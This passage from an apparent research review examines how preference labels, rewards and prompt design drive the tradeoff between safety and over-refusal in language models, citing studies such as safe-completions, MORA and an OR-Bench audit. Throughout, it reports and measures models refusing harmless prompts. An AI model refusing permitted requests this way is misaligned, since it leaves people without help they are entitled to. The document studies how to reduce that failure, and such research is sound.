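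| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based model was less safe than the one trained on human labels but refused far fewer harmless prompts. Its safety score was 97.3%. Linear interpolation between the other two models predicts that a model with that score would refuse about 9.5% of harmless prompts, and the rule-based model refused 6.5 percentage points fewer. Some of that gap could arise because the trade-off curve between safety and refusals is usually better than a straight line between two models. Mu and colleagues did not vary the weight on the human labels, so their results can't rule this out.

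The comparison also does not rule out label errors. Human annotators agreed with only 85% of the automated system's "harmless" classifications. If some of the disagreements were human mistakes, they would have trained the model to over-refuse.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) made a larger change in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They based the reward on the content of the answer instead of on whether the model was right to refuse, and OpenAI used this approach in GPT-5. They score safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1 and multiply the two. A dangerous answer gets no reward however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets less than one that offers safe alternatives.

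Suppose a request has three possible answers: full instructions (helpfulness 1, safety 0), a bare refusal (helpfulness 0.1, safety 1), and a general explanation without dangerous details (helpfulness 0.6, safety 1). A model that only chooses between complying and refusing can trade safety for helpfulness, but when it is fully safe, its helpfulness is at most 0.1. Changing the labeling rule to reward the general explanation raises that limit to 0.6, even though the labels under the old rule may all have been correct.

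In a controlled experiment, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with refusal training and the other with a new method. Outside reviewers compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

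OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that it previously refused to give. The reviewers did not see the policy, so their ratings don't simply measure compliance with it. This is good evidence that a different training target can improve both safety and helpfulness, although we can't separate the effect of the new reward from that of the new policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that likewise favours explanations and safer alternatives over bare refusals.

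### Does a new rule count as cleaning?

Changing a label to fit a new rule can look exactly like correcting a mistake. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) combine existing labels into a single ranking that puts safe and helpful answers first, followed by safe but unhelpful ones, unsafe and unhelpful ones, and finally unsafe but helpful ones. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, their method reverses the preference. The annotator correctly identified the more helpful answer, so the reversal reflects a decision about how to combine the two goals. They proved that training on this ranking is equivalent to training on a particular combination of separate safety and helpfulness rewards.

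A label is an error if a careful annotator following the original instructions would change it. By this standard, using separate labels, rule-based rewards or safe-completions does not count as cleaning. Labels collected for a different question from the developer's also need a new judgment rather than a correction. A judge model may fix mistakes and apply a new policy in the same pass. To separate these two effects, a developer could have experts relabel a sample under both the old and the new instructions, then train on each version.

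Mu and colleagues encountered the same ambiguity with a reward model trained on outdated safety data. Adding rules made the resulting assistant safer and cut over-refusal by 10 percentage points. The old labels may have been accurate when annotators made them and become wrong only when the safety policy changed.

### Missing answers and single-purpose prompts

A model can also learn the wrong behavior from correct labels when the data leave out an important comparison. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety labels refused every harmless prompt in their evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the training data came with a low-ranked refusal, and high-ranked refusals outnumbered low-ranked ones by three to one. The reward model had too few examples in which refusing was the wrong answer, and this led to over-refusal even though safety data made up just 1%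 of its training set.

To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal. The retrained model, shown in the table above, refused about 15% of harmless prompts. Cleaning the original labels could not have added the missing comparisons.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that the prompts themselves limit what training can achieve. They call their method MORA. A request that is purely harmful has no answer that is both safe and fully responsive, so a model trained on such requests learns safety at the expense of helpfulness. They first trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on ordinary prompts, measuring harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of overtly harmful requests, and helpfulness on general instructions:

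| Training data | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| Safety pairs only | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| Helpfulness pairs only | 30.00% | 68.32% |
| Both, 16 sampled answers per prompt | 99.52% | 54.41% |
| Both, 32 sampled answers per prompt | 99.61% | 53.04% |
| Both, 64 sampled answers per prompt | 99.42% | 54.33% |

Sampling more than 16 answers brought no improvement. MORA instead merges a harmful request with an unrelated harmless one, so that the best response helps with the harmless part and declines the harmful one. The model trained this way gave harmless answers 96.54% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 79.13%.

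The jump from 54% to 79% in helpfulness overstates the effect of the prompts, because the experiment in the table used HelpSteer2 for its helpfulness data and MORA used UltraFeedback. A fairer comparison is with a method that also used UltraFeedback and chose pairs with large reward differences, but kept the original prompts. That method reached 70.06% on helpfulness and 94.03% on harmlessness, so MORA led by about nine points on helpfulness and 2.5 on harmlessness.

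Even this smaller lead does not separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the labels. For each rewritten prompt, Huang and colleagues generated new answers, labelled them with a safety classifier and a reward model, and kept only prompts that produced both safe and unsafe answers. They then chose the version with the largest reward difference. The study lacks a control that puts the original prompts through the same sampling, labelling and selection, then trains on an equal number of pairs.

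Part of the apparent ceiling also comes from how helpfulness is defined. The judge was told to ignore whether an answer was dangerous, so a correct refusal of a purely harmful request was bound to score poorly. Under OpenAI's safe-completions rule, a refusal that offers useful alternatives can score well. Because Huang and colleagues tested safety only on overtly harmful requests, their results don't show whether MORA reduces over-refusal.

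*Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding more safety data did not consistently make models safer and tended to reduce their general ability. A Llama 3 model trained on 14,000 selected safety examples scored 90.2% on safety, compared with 77.5% for one trained with ordinary DPO on 60,000. The smaller set had a different mix of risks, but the training method also ignored less important parts of each answer, so the choice of examples may not explain the whole difference.

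### When correct refusals spread

Over-refusal can arise even when every refusal in the training data is correct. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded toxic.

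This happens because a gradient step that makes the model more likely to refuse one prompt also affects others, roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are. Lu and colleagues found that this similarity stayed high throughout training between toxic prompts and harmless ones that sounded toxic.

In an invented example, a model initially refuses 12% of harmful prompts (log-odds of −2) and 2% of alarming but harmless ones (log-odds of −4). Training raises the log-odds on harmful prompts by 5, so the model refuses 95% of them. If three-quarters of that increase carries over to the alarming prompts, the model refuses 44% of those. Weaker training, with an increase of 4, lowers the figures to 88% and 27%. If the share that carries over is fixed, changing the strength of training therefore reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If only a quarter of the original increase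 of 5 carries over, the model can refuse 95% of harmful prompts and 6% of alarming ones.

Lu and colleagues tried to reduce this carryover before teaching the model to refuse. They used 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless prompts that sounded toxic, and trained the model to represent the two groups differently in its middle layers. The refusal data stayed the same. They also tried simply adding the 250 harmless prompts to the ordinary training data. The table shows how often the models answered alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, and how often they responded safely to harmful prompts:

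| Training | Qwen, harmless prompts answered | Qwen, safe responses | Llama, harmless prompts answered | Llama, safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 34% | 95% | 59% | 93% |
| With harmless prompts added | 53% | 95% | 59% | 91% |
| With representations separated first | 71% | 94% | 85% | 91% |

Separating the representations greatly reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety, although the quality of ordinary answers fell somewhat. This is strong evidence that generalization contributes to the tradeoff independently of wrong refusal labels. But the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and preference training can also include pairs that label a needless refusal as the worse answer. The extra stage also used new labels showing which prompts were toxic, so it added outside information, as some cleaning methods do.

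### How models differ in practice

If safety always required over-refusal, models that refused more harmless requests should comply with fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested this on 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.03). These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
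|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

An individual model may still face a tradeoff despite the lack of correlation across models, because each model can have its own frontier. But some models are far from the best combinations that others of similar size achieve. Qwen2.5 7B did much better than Airavata on both measures. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, over-refusal fell by two-thirds at the same model size, with no clear change in unsafe answers.

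The audit covers older open models, such as Llama 2 and 3 and Qwen 1.5 to 2.5, and none of the leading proprietary systems of late 2026. Its measure of unsafe answers also depends heavily on the judge. The correlation between two judge models was 0.99 on over-refusal but only 0.36 on unsafe answers. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the differences between model families to post-training, but they did not examine the training data, so they can't say how much of those differences came from label errors.

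### The room left for label errors

Missing comparisons and the spread of refusals make some label errors matter more. A model needs examples of alarming but harmless prompts to learn where refusals should stop, and there may be few of them. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 300 compare a useful answer to such a prompt with a needless refusal. If annotators get 60% of those 300 wrong, as in the earlier 1,000-prompt example, the 180 errors make up only 0.18% of the dataset, but they would teach the model to prefer refusals on the prompts it most needs to learn to answer.

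Correcting those 180 labels could therefore move the frontier, but if the 300 pairs were missing, cleaning would not help. A developer could test this by training on raw and cleaned labels, each with and without a few hundred carefully checked pairs of this kind. If cleaning the rest of the data helps only when the checked pairs are absent, its benefit came mainly from correcting labels near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.
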